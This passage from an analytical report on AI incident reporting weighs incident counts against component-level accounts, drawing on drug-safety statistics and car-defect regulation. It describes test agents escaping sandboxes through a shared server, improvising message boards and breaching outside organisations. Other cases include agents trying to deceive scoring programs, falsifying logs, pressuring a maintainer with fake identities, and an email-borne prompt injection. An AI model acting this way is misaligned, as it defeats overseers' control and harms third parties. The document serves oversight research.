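The method produces leads that someone has to check. Evans and colleagues applied it to 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 signals. Further evaluation found that 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease, and 17% needed more investigation. Analysts who search thousands of combinations can also correct for the number of comparisons. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, which uses Japanese reports on antibiotics, adds a procedure that limits the expected share of alarms that are false. This suits an agency with enough staff to investigate many leads, because it allows more false alarms when there are more real ones.

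The ratio compares reports, and developers may have different reporting habits, so the developer with the best monitor can look the worst. Suppose that agents get past web filters equally often at every company, but the first developer catches every case while the others catch one in 19. The others' 10 reports then stand for 190 events. If they had reported all of them, the ratio would drop from 19 to about 1.2.

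*Influence of differential source patterns in the detection of signals*, a study of reports on a class of cancer drugs, lists several ways reporting habits distort such comparisons. People report more about new or notorious products and about serious reactions, and reporting patterns vary between doctors and patients and between regions. AI developers are also sensitive to publicity. Anthropic began searching its own records for escapes on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

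The study also mentions masking, in which many reports on one product hide a signal about another. If a rival model generated 200 extra reports of agents getting past web filters, the share of such reports among all other models' reports would rise from 1.1% to 18%, and the first model's ratio would fall to about 1.1 even though that model hadn't changed. A failure mode that was equally common in every model would give a ratio of 1, however dangerous it was. The ratio can also rise when a model improves. If the developer halved the model's 48 other reports but didn't fix the web-filter problem, the ratio would rise from 19 to 31.

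### Denominators and the mix of use

The proportional reporting ratio is a substitute for a rate, which requires a denominator. *Adverse event signals associated with targeted therapy plus chemotherapy in colorectal cancer* points out that the American drug regulator's database has no denominator because it doesn't record how many patients took each drug. Frontier developers are better placed than drug makers to provide one, because most of their models' activity runs on their own servers, where they can count it.

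After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Those six runs are about four in every 100,000 reviewed.

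But a denominator can also mislead if it doesn't measure opportunities for the failure. In all three of Anthropic's incidents, a misconfiguration had left an environment connected to the internet when it should have been sealed. Runs in properly sealed environments gave the models little chance to reach outside systems, so including them makes the rate look lower than it was in the misconfigured environments. Anthropic's post doesn't include the number of misconfigured runs. A count of runs also ignores their length, even though an agent that works for ten hours has more opportunities to go wrong than one that works for ten minutes.

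Changes in the mix of use can reverse the apparent trend in safety. In a hypothetical first quarter, customers hold a million chat sessions, with one incident per 10,000, and 100,000 agent sessions, with 30 per 10,000. Chat produces 100 incidents and agents produce 300, for a total of 400. In the next quarter, the developer cuts the agSents' incident rate by a third, to 20 per 10,000 sessions, and customers respond by using agents twice as much. Now 900,000 chat sessions produce 90 incidents and 200,000 agent sessions produce 400. The total has risen by 4.5 standard deviations to 490, and the overall rate has risen too because the number of sessions hasn't changed, even though agents have become safer and chat is as safe as before. A regulator needs both incidents and sessions split by type of use to see this.

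### Better monitoring raises counts

A developer can only count the incidents it notices. If 1,000 incidents occur in a quarter and its monitors catch 40% of them, it reports 400. If better models then reduce incidents to 800 and better monitors catch 60% of them, it reports 480. A control chart would show a deterioration of four standard deviations, even though incidents had fallen by a fifth.

Anthropic's own count changed in this way in September, when it disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first review had missed a set of test sessions, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. The omission came to light while staff were compiling records for METR, and the company blamed its haste to publish and its reliance on AI agents to find the relevant records, according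 to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026). Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found the four known incidents again, but no new one of equal or greater severity. This result does not show how many less severe incidents there were.

The fourth incident also complicates any quarterly chart. A chart by date of discovery would place all four incidents between July and September, although the earliest happened in January. A chart by date of occurrence would be more accurate, but officials would have to keep revising quarters they thought were closed. Complaints from victims wouldn't have alerted officials sooner. When Anthropic contacted the organisations affected by the first three incidents, the two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

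### The UK's 122 test runs

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a small set of counts that illustrates most of these difficulties. Its *Incident Report* describes how staff gave agents open access to the internet and set them a hacking challenge on simulated company networks. They ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

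Knowing how many runs each model had makes the split between models more informative. Mythos 5 had 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions must have been Mythos 5's. Unsanctioned actions therefore occurred in 21% of Mythos 5's runs and 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Whether that gap could be chance depends on whether one counts runs or actions. If the two models were equally prone to such behaviour and every run were independent, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about once in 60 tries. If each of the 19 actions were instead an independent event, it would occur about once in 600. AISI warns against treating the actions as independent, because the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The runs weren't fully independent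 either, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

The Poisson model doesn't hold when incidents cluster this way. If a developer's 400 incidents a quarter came in batches of four, each with a common cause, the standard deviation would double from 20 to 40. The total would then exceed the control limit of 460 by chance in about one of every 16 quarters, compared with fewer than one in 600 under the Poisson model.

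People also count the same events differently. The AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)*, a page in a public catalogue of AI failures, lists all 19 actions as one incident. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) puts Anthropic's three intrusions into one entry, but Anthropic counted three incidents in six runs. AISI's events could therefore appear in a table as 1, 10 or 19. Unless a regulator defines the unit in advance, a developer that counts actions will look far worse than one that counts investigations.

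The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs between them, which is weak evidence of safety. If each had about nine runs, a model that misbehaved in 28% of runs would still have a one in 20 chance of a clean record. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that other models made the same kind of unsanctioned attack in later simulations of similar situations. The 17 to 2 split describes one evaluation and shouldn't serve as a general ranking.

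AISI's rate of 8% of runs is also about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate of four in 100,000. A regulator can attribute little of this difference to the models, because AISI deliberately gave every agent internet access, while Anthropic's figure includes a large number of runs in which the models may never have had it.

The counts leave out what happened. An attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, backed by fake identities that pressed the maintainer to approve it, counts the same as the mildest action on the list. The split by model also attributes every action to a model, although AISI found that in some runs a misconfigured prompt had led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI discovered the activity only because the agent had sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. If the agent had used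 a less conspicuous route, the count might have been zero for some time. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 records of earlier evaluations, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Such a search can raise the count for past months without any change in how models behave now.

### Trends, repairs and missing reports

Counts work best for frequent events that developers already know how to recognise. If the average is 400 a quarter, officials can spot a lasting 20% rise at once without reading the individual reports. If they also know that monitoring and usage have stayed much the same, they can take the rise seriously before anyone has explained it.

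Regulators can also use counts to check repairs. If a component averages 40 incidents a quarter and the developer replaces its web filter, a fall to 15 is about four standard deviations and good evidence that the repair worked. The average should cover several quarters before the repair, because a component that officials single out after one unusually bad quarter will probably have fewer incidents in the next, even if nobody fixes it.

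Regulators can also use counts to spot missing reports. If comparable developers average 10 reports a quarter and one sends none, chance is very unlikely to be the reason, since a developer with the same average would have a quarter without reports about once in 22,000 quarters. That developer may have safer models, weaker monitors or a habit of not reporting, and an official would have good reason to ask which. Officials can also check counts against press coverage. According to The Business Times, OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki until Reuters reported it. An official who read about such a case could ask whether the company's total included it.

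A developer can test its own search by checking whether it finds incidents that staff already know about. Anthropic's wider search found all four such incidents, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20, and the uncertainty is greater if the company designed the search with those four in mind.

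## What do incident and component reports reveal that counts do not?

A failure mode that has occurred only once or twice won't stand out in a count, however narrow the categories. A written account of one event can still reveal it if the records show how the failure happened.

On 12 May 2026, during a training run at OpenAI, an agent needed a data file that it couldn't reach, so it asked for the file in a note on an internal server that supplied agents with software packages. OpenAI hadn't intended the server to carry messages, but other agents began finding and leaving similar notes the next day. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the server, partly by using information from the notes. OpenAI described these events in its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, during which agents used a later version of this message board.

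In a quarterly count, the first note would have added one incident to a heading such as "test environment", or nothing if the developer counted only harmful events. An official who read a description of the note would have learned that agents in separate runs could communicate through a shared server, and that an agent with a blocked task might ask others for help. One case is enough to establish that this is possible if the log contains the note and a reply, because the official can see how the message travelled. Drug regulators, by contrast, need many reports of headaches to link them to a drug, because people also get headaches without taking it. An official can't tell from one event how often agents will communicate this way, or whether other companies' models would.

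Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face, an internal OpenAI team observed an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

### Eight components of an AI system

To describe a failure by component, a developer has to decide what the components are. The model is only one of them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the findings of METR and Redwood Research on the July breach. Together with OpenAI's report, their account shows at least eight components at work:

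- The model version: about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.
- The instructions and surrounding software: OpenAI told the agents to attack each target only through a specified weakness. It ran them without the standing instructions and software that customers' agents have, which in its later experiments could reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold.
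- Tool permissions: many research runs used the same credentials for the package server.
- The test environment: the package server, a program called Artifactory, had unknown flaws that gave agents a route to the internet.
- The monitor: automated checks of models' written reasoning had concentrated on coding agents that staff used, and much less on research runs.
- The scoring program: agents assumed that it would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained by cheating, but OpenAI had not built that check.
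- Human supervision: on 27 June, on-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue.
- Outside contractors and suppliers: another company, JFrog, had developed Artifactory, and the developers of ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks, estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to attack in the required way.

Before July, few people would have put the scoring program on such a list, because it had no role in security. But agents worked out within hours how to generate the answers to their tasks, then spent days trying to deceive a check that didn't exist. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked.

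### What the proposed forms ask for

Three proposals for incident reports differ in how many of these components they cover. The OECD framework mainly covers the event and its harm, and makes even the system's version optional.

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), published in January 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provides a template for mandatory reporting. The template requires reports of near misses as well as harmful events. It asks for the technical and human factors that contributed and the safeguards that were already in place. For technical information, it asks the developer to attach a system card, a model card and a datasheet, which describe the system, the model and its training data.

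Those documents are useful background, but a developer usually writes them before an incident. A model card for the research model could have explained how OpenAI trained it without mentioning the package server or the unsolvable tasks. The template has no field for activity logs, although Dixon and Frase recommend that an independent agency investigate facts that are not apparent when a company files its report.

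*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the evidence an investigator would need and sorts the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from training and design. Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information in a particular run. Cognitive errors cover an agent's failures to notice an input, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry it out. The term "cognitive errors" describes observable behaviour and does not imply that agents think as people do.

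The main evidence is the activity log, which records every input and output of each part of the agent. It includes prompts, web pages, the model's written reasoning, its actions and the decisions of any filters. By default, a report would contain a redacted log, the exact model and system version, and a description of the tools. The developer would keep the full log, with times and identifiers, for investigators who ask.

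| Information | CSET template | OECD framework | Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | In the attached model card | Optional | Exact version in every report |
| Safeguards and monitors | Safeguards in place before the event | No separate field | Decisions of filters, in the log |
| Tools and permissions | No separate field | No separate field among the mandatory ones | Tool, version, permitted actions and access rules |
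| Activity log | No separate field | Possible as supporting material | Redacted in the report; full version kept for investigators |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* illustrates the value of logs with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data without any action by the user. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from the public information whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request or had recognised them and complied anyway. Those explanations call for different repairs. The model's inputs, reasoning and outputs could help an investigator choose between them, whereas even a perfect description of the harm would not.

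Even the most detailed of the three proposals has no separate heading for a scoring program or for a supervisor's decision to continue a test. Logs would contain traces of both, but someone would have to look for them while the logs still existed. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after a violation of its usage policies. A 30-day limit on test logs would be too short for a case such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic took about two months to detect.

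### The Hugging Face breach in three reports

A count would have recorded the July breach as one incident, perhaps under "test environment". OpenAI (2026) described it briefly in the title of its first public notice, on 21 July, as a "security incident during model evaluation". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) opens with more detail, explaining that models in a cybersecurity test got round the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. A developer could put that sentence on California's form almost unchanged.

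The August reports by OpenAI and by Wijk and colleagues give a regulator much more to work with:

| A regulator's question | Count | Short statement | Component-level account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model acted? | No answer | OpenAI models in a test | Mainly an unreleased model trained for persistence |
| How did the agents get out? | No answer | They got round isolation controls | Through flaws in a package server that many runs shared |
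| Why did they keep going? | No answer | No answer | Many had unsolvable tasks and were looking for ways to deceive the scoring program |
| Had staff seen warnings? | No answer | No answer | Yes, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July |
| Did the first repair work? | No answer | No answer | No; agents reached the internet again the day after testing resumed |
| What should other developers check? | No answer | The isolation of their tests | Shared servers, unsolvable tasks and monitoring of research runs |

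OpenAI's failed repair is the strongest argument for the longer account. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had made the package server unavailable, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credentials from new runs and blocked the routes it knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server. They also used a different method to start a new message board there.

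A short statement on 6 July could truthfully have described a compromised server and a completed repair. The component-level account shows that the repair fixed particular flaws but left the wider problem, which was that agents with every incentive to cheat could still write to a server they shared. The responders to the 27 June alert had already linked the activity to a message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the board or understand its significance. They might have learned this from a written component-level report if they had read it.

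More detail also lets outsiders check a developer's explanation, and in this case the two August accounts don't fully agree. OpenAI describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and Fortune (2026) had given a similar explanation on 29 July. Wijk and colleagues think that learning how to deceive the scoring program mattered more, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. A developer that accepted OpenAI's explanation would hide its answer keys better, while one that accepted Wijk and colleagues' explanation would remove unsolvable tasks and reconsider what agents infer about scoring.

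The accounts also differ on how reliable the logs are. OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they reviewed, in which agents had falsified some tool use. These cases were small tests of the technique. The two statements may refer to different copies of the logs, but a regulator with only OpenAI's report would have had no reason to ask which copies it meant.

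The independent review had its own restrictions. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They report that, except where they say otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. Almost all the transcripts they read came from the week of 7 to 13 July, which Fortune (2026) also gives as the review period. The review did not cover the earlier message boards or the training that may have encouraged them. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's account for the period when a warning would have been most useful.

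### Different alerts from one server

The warnings before the breach looked unrelated. In late May, staff saw an agent exchanging messages and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool detected a scan of the internal network. Late on 4 July, the package server failed, and a monitoring alert followed on 5 July. On 19 July, after the intrusion, another alert flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the server.

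A developer could reasonably have filed these four incidents under "model behaviour", "network security", "infrastructure" and "access control". Each category would have gained one incident, far too few to trigger a statistical alarm. If each incident had a short report listing the component involved, all four reports would have listed the package server. An analyst who searched for that server could have compared the reports without knowing in advance that agents might use such a server as a message board.

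Exact details can also connect reports from different companies. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI, a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service. While responding to the intrusion, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of OpenAI's server and the same account on the outside service. These matches showed that the attack on Hugging Face and the misconduct of OpenAI's agents were probably the same event, which counts would have listed separately as one cyberattack and one test failure.

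Researchers can also link events by their causes long afterward if someone recorded each one. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* draws on more than 200 cases from a public incident database and sorts the causes into six mechanisms, some intentional and others unintentional. Totals by type of harm could not have supported this sorting, because the same harm can arise in several ways. But the six mechanisms are too broad to guide a repair, and the database relies largely on news articles, which rarely explain what happened inside a developer's systems.

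### Links between companies

The other test incidents of 2026 show that the links an analyst finds depend on how incidents are coded. Anthropic left its tests open to the internet by mistake, AISI gave its agents access on purpose, and OpenAI's agents broke through a control meant to stop them. A regulator with one code for "test environment" would group these incidents together and might recommend the same fix for each.

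A more specific code for "internet access open by mistake" would link Anthropic's three cases and leave out the AISI and OpenAI cases. That grouping would be right for a warning about configuration checks, but it would hide what the two excluded cases have in common. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt had made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules. At OpenAI, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In both organisations, agents broke the rules when success within them appeared hopeless. A field recording whether the task was solvable would have linked the two cases.

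The incidents are also linked by agents' improvised ways of communicating. One of AISI's agents left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found. OpenAI's agents turned a German wiki and the package server into message boards. Wijk and colleagues note that several OpenAI researchers said the models involved had generally tended to create such boards since at least May, and that similar boards had appeared in incidents with other companies' agents. The incidents involved different hosts and models from at least two developers, so a category for faulty servers would not have connected them all.

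A regulator could now add a code for unauthorised communication between agents, but in April it probably wouldn't have thought to. Codes work well for finding more cases of a failure that someone already understands, while written descriptions give analysts a chance to understand a new one. Analysts need both, because nobody can reread thousands of descriptions every time someone finds a new pattern.

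Incidents at different developers can share a cause, such as a contractor's mistake, that none of the developers can see. Suppose a company runs security tests for three developers and copies the same faulty network setting into each test. Each developer that has an incident may consider it an isolated mistake. If the first two reports name the contractor and the setting, the regulator can find the common source and warn the third developer.

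Such a field would help officials examine claims that incidents are unconnected. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a post on a personal website, that OpenAI said other incidents involving AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, were separate from the breach. Separate incidents can have different agents and victims but still share a supplier, a test design or a behaviour the models learned in training. Officials would have to compare the components before ruling out a common cause.

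### Who noticed, and when

A report on one event can also record who discovered it and how long that took, which helps a regulator judge the developer's monitoring. OpenAI's agents first got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, but OpenAI did not connect its agents with the intrusion until 20 July. The alert that started its investigation was about activity by agents inside OpenAI's own network that had played no part in the attack. If those agents had been less active, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face.

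OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is useful to a regulator because it identifies the component that should have worked. However, OpenAI is judging its own fix against an attack whose details it already knew.

Developers cannot rely on victims to detect incidents, as the organisations that missed Anthropic's intrusions showed. An official who saw one of the visa applications that another Anthropic model filed would also have had little reason to suspect an AI test. A count by date of discovery would not distinguish such cases from an incident that staff stopped within minutes. If reports gave the dates of occurrence and discovery and named whoever raised the alarm, a regulator could see which developers find their own incidents and which learn of them by luck.

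### When nobody knows the cause

A component-level form that requires a single cause can force developers to guess when no one knows the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that the new version flattered users excessively. Its engineers had made several changes that each looked beneficial, and they could only suggest that the combination may have caused the problem. Ezell and colleagues use the case to show how little researchers understand about how training choices produce behaviour.

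The explanation for the message board is also incomplete. OpenAI reviewed training records and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards after probing their environment for tools they weren't supposed to use, and that this probing increased during one of the research model's training runs. It also believes that agents applied what they had learned from an approved collaboration tool to unapproved channels. Both explanations are plausible, but a rise during one training run does not show which part of the training caused it, and the independent researchers were not asked to check.

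According to The Decoder, METR would like independent researchers to investigate whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned measures would deal with the causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. A developer that files a report within days should therefore be allowed to write "cause unknown", but it can still give the model version, the tools and the sequence of events.

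The model's written reasoning helps investigators, but Ezell and colleagues point out that it doesn't always reflect the process that produced an answer. They also cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide the intention and cheat anyway. In the July breach, the written reasoning often explicitly mentioned deceiving the scoring program, which is good evidence of that aim. The absence of such statements would be weaker evidence that a model had no such aim.

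Another difficulty with long logs is that people need AI to read them. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The model, which had also run some of the agents in the attack, made errors that the researchers didn't catch for some time. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's software under an innocent-looking description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers found no specific case of the model lying to them but were not confident they would have noticed one. A regulator that asks for complete logs will face the same problem and have fewer specialists to deal with it.

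### More than one cause, and the advantage of hindsight

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the July breach was as much a failure of alignment, meaning the model's pursuit of its developer's intentions, as of security. A form with a single box for the failed component would have forced a misleading choice, because "test environment" would have sent the case to network engineers and "model" to the people who train it. OpenAI also found that agents' behaviour does not always fit established categories of safety or security incident, and that responders needed expertise from several teams.

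Ezell and colleagues warn that even their broad groups overlap. An agent's reward is part of its design but also defines its task, so an analyst could classify a badly chosen reward under either. A form can reduce this problem by allowing several codes and requiring a sentence on how the coded factors were connected. However, more codes per incident would also produce more accidental links between incidents, since two long lists are likely to share a code.

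In hindsight, a component shared by several incidents looks more revealing than it was. The four alerts at OpenAI all involved the package server, but many research runs used that server. If 90% of all incidents involved it in some way, the chance that four randomly chosen incidents all did would be about 66%. If only 10% did, the chance would be one in 10,000. An analyst therefore needs to know how widely the developers use a component before drawing conclusions from its appearance in several reports. It also helps if developers report that the component failed, because the fact that a server was running at the time does not explain an incident.

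OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its report describes the alerts that preceded the breach, and a reader who knows the outcome can connect them in minutes. Responders in June didn't know what would happen and presumably had other alerts to handle. To test whether component-level reports would have helped them, researchers could mix the reports from before July with many that led to no incident, then ask analysts who don't know the outcome which ones are related.

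## What did carmakers' counts by component catch and miss?

For more than twenty years, carmakers have sent counts by component to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American agency that can order recalls. NHTSA also receives records of some individual events. Car safety is the closest precedent for the choice between counts and individual records because the same officials had both kinds of data on the same defects, and auditors later traced how they used each.

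### Tyres and the TREAD Act

In August 2000 the tyre maker Firestone recalled millions of tyres, most of them on Ford Explorers, because the tread could peel off at speed and the car could then roll over. NHTSA eventually linked more than 200 deaths to the tyres. Before the recall, the companies already had much of the evidence in claims for injury and damage, and Ford had been replacing tyres in other countries. Congress responded within months with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act.

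The Act was meant to get such evidence to the regulator sooner. According to NHTSA's *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023), the Act required the agency to collect data on claims for deaths and serious injuries and aggregate data on property damage. NHTSA could also ask for other information that might help identify a defect, as long as this didn't unduly burden manufacturers. Manufacturers must also report foreign recalls of vehicles similar to those they sell in the United States.

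NHTSA's rule of 2002, which it calls early warning reporting, combines several levels of detail. Every quarter, larger manufacturers send:

- counts of consumer complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and field reports, split by make, model, model year and component;
- an entry for each claim or notice of a death or injury, with the vehicle, the date, the place and the component that allegedly contributed;
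- copies of field reports, which are accounts of a fault by the manufacturer's staff or representatives, but not those written by dealers.

Makers of cars and other light vehicles now use 25 component codes. Most stand for systems such as steering or airbags, but fire and rollover also have codes. For a car that has been on sale for ten model years, a maker can report 1,000 counts a quarter (25 codes, ten model years and four kinds of count). A new fault should stand out in a table this detailed if all the reports of it are counted in the same cell.

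### One ignition switch, five headings

General Motors (GM) fitted some of its small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A driver's knee or a bump in the road could move the key from "run" to "accessory". This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States. By June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

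NHTSA had received its first data on the defect in 2003. The Transportation Department's inspector general reconstructed what happened to the data in an audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA’s Efforts* (2015). Five of the documents show how the codes scattered the evidence:

| NHTSA received | What the document described | Code |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | An owner's Saturn Ion shut off three times when the driver's knee hit the keys | "Unknown or Other" and a headlight switch |
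| March 2005 | A GM employee's Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on a highway when a knee hit the key holder | Engine and engine cooling |
| February 2007 | A GM service bulletin warned of keys turning by accident and electrical systems losing power | Steering |
| May 2007 | A GM employee's Pontiac Solstice shut off several times when a knee hit the key ring | Electrical |
| June 2007 | A police report on a fatal Cobalt crash named the ignition switch and the airbags | None of the listed components |

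NHTSA's contractors coded the first document and GM coded the others. The headlight code was wrong, but some of the others were defensible. A stalled engine is an engine problem, an ignition switch is an electrical part, and according to the bulletin, the fault was more likely while the car was turning. The early warning list had no code for the ignition switch, so even careful staff could have split the evidence between two or three codes.

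The switch also had two effects that looked unrelated. Some drivers reported that the engine had died and they had restarted the car. Others, or their families, reported a crash in which the airbags had failed to inflate. An analyst could connect the two kinds of report only by knowing that the airbags might not deploy when the key was in "accessory". An analyst who didn't know this would see the stalls as a nuisance and attribute the crash reports to a fault in the airbags themselves.

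### What NHTSA did with the warnings

The counts did produce a warning. In March 2007, an analyst on NHTSA's early warning team referred a trend of airbags failing to deploy in Cobalts. That September, a member of the agency's screening staff proposed an investigation of Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. The proposal correctly described the airbag failures but did not mention the ignition switch as a cause.

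NHTSA already had documents that mentioned the ignition switch. One was a police report by a Wisconsin state trooper, who had searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints of Cobalts turning off while someone was driving. From these and the wreck, the trooper concluded that the key had probably moved to "accessory" and prevented the airbags from deploying. NHTSA's special crash investigators examined the same accident and in April 2007 also named the switch as a possible cause. The recall came seven years later, so the connection could be made without hindsight.

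In 2007, two members of NHTSA's defects office reviewed the file on that crash. An early warning analyst left the position of the key out of his summary. An airbag investigator noted the position but blamed the delay between the car's first and final impacts. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, the special crash investigators said they had sent their own report to the defects office, which said its staff had not reviewed it.

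In November 2007 a panel decided against opening an investigation. Its members believed that the airbags had not deployed because the drivers weren't wearing seatbelts and the cars had left the road. The airbag investigator also argued that airbag complaints were no more common for these cars than for similar ones. A senior official asked for more information because people had died, and the panel wanted someone to monitor the problem. The employee given that task left in 2008, and nobody took it over.

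A screener reconsidered the proposal in 2010 but dropped it because the rate of complaints was falling. The next year, NHTSA compared 22 vehicles with possible airbag problems. The Cobalt ranked only 15th for consumer complaints, but second for injuries and fourth for deaths in the manufacturers' early warning data. The injury and death claims were a better guide to severity than the complaints, but they still did not lead anyone to the switch.

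Individual reports were little more help in the two years before the recall. Between 2012 and 2013, GM submitted 13 field reports on Cobalt airbags that the auditors thought might involve the switch. NHTSA's staff read only one of them before the recall. GM had started sending documents in a newer word-processing format that the agency's screening software could not open, and nobody noticed until after the recall.

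Screeners also judged single complaints by whether they fitted a trend. In 2013 and early 2014, owners sent 926 complaints about the cars that GM later recalled, and the first screener forwarded 27 for further review. Eleven of those alleged that front airbags had failed to deploy, but the next reviewers set them aside, citing "no actionable trend" or minimal hazard. This defeated the purpose of reading individual cases, since a single well-described stall could have revealed how the switch worked.

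The case is weaker evidence for detailed reports than it first appears. The counts led staff to the airbags but not to the cause, which was in the documents. But the documents helped only readers who knew how the parts interacted and had time to look. The DOT Office of Inspector General did not assess whether GM had fully disclosed what it knew, so we can't tell from the audit how much earlier a more candid manufacturer could have ended the problem.

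### The 2015 audit

Much of the audit concerns the regulations' component codes, which then numbered 24 for vehicles. An average vehicle may have more than 15,000 components, or over 600 for each code. NHTSA's staff told the auditors that a manufacturer could report a faulty airbag part inside a seat under airbags, seats or the electrical system. When manufacturers asked which code to use, staff let them choose. The heads of NHTSA's investigation divisions considered the resulting counts of little use.

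Some manufacturers used their discretion to make faults look milder. According to staff, a few wrote phrases such as "strange odor" rather than "fire" in field reports so that the incident would not be coded as a fire. Field reports also varied in detail. One company sent a few lines on the customer's complaint, while another included the technician's analysis, the root cause and whether the repair had worked.

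NHTSA rarely checked what it received. It had the power to inspect manufacturers' records but had never used it for early warning data, and the director of its defects office told the auditors that the office relied on an "honor system". Its requests for the documents behind the counts fell from an average of 23 a year in 2006–2009 to four a year in 2010–2014. Honda left about 1,700 claims of death and injury out of its reports over 11 years. NHTSA's staff had asked about inconsistencies in Honda's data by early 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company reported the omission itself in October 2014.

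The DOT Office of Inspector General also consulted statisticians on how NHTSA analysed the counts. NHTSA ran four tests but did not consistently work out what the results would look like if no car had a defect. Without that baseline, it could not tell a real trend from chance. One test should have given the same answer every time on the same data, but staff reported different answers, and managers didn't see this as a problem. The people who interpreted the tests had no training in statistics.

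Reading individual complaints was no more reliable. One employee did the first screening of about 330 complaints a day while spending half his time on other work, which left about 44 seconds per complaint in an eight-hour day. He set aside around 90% of them. He estimated that half to three quarters of complaints named the wrong part and a quarter gave too little information to judge.

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the audit's recommendations, which included checking how manufacturers assign codes, giving guidance on what field reports should contain, and working out which test scores are statistically significant. The last would help with the counts it already had. A regulator of frontier AI will face similar problems if it lets each developer choose the codes and has too few people to read the descriptions.

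### Where the counts helped

The counts were more useful than the failures of one case suggest. NHTSA's defects office prepared three proposals on Cobalts and Ions, about airbags and the loss of electric power steering, and early warning referrals supported all three. The steering fault had a better outcome than the airbag fault. NHTSA opened an investigation into the steering in 2010, and GM recalled more than a million cars that March. Complaints from owners also supported the steering case.

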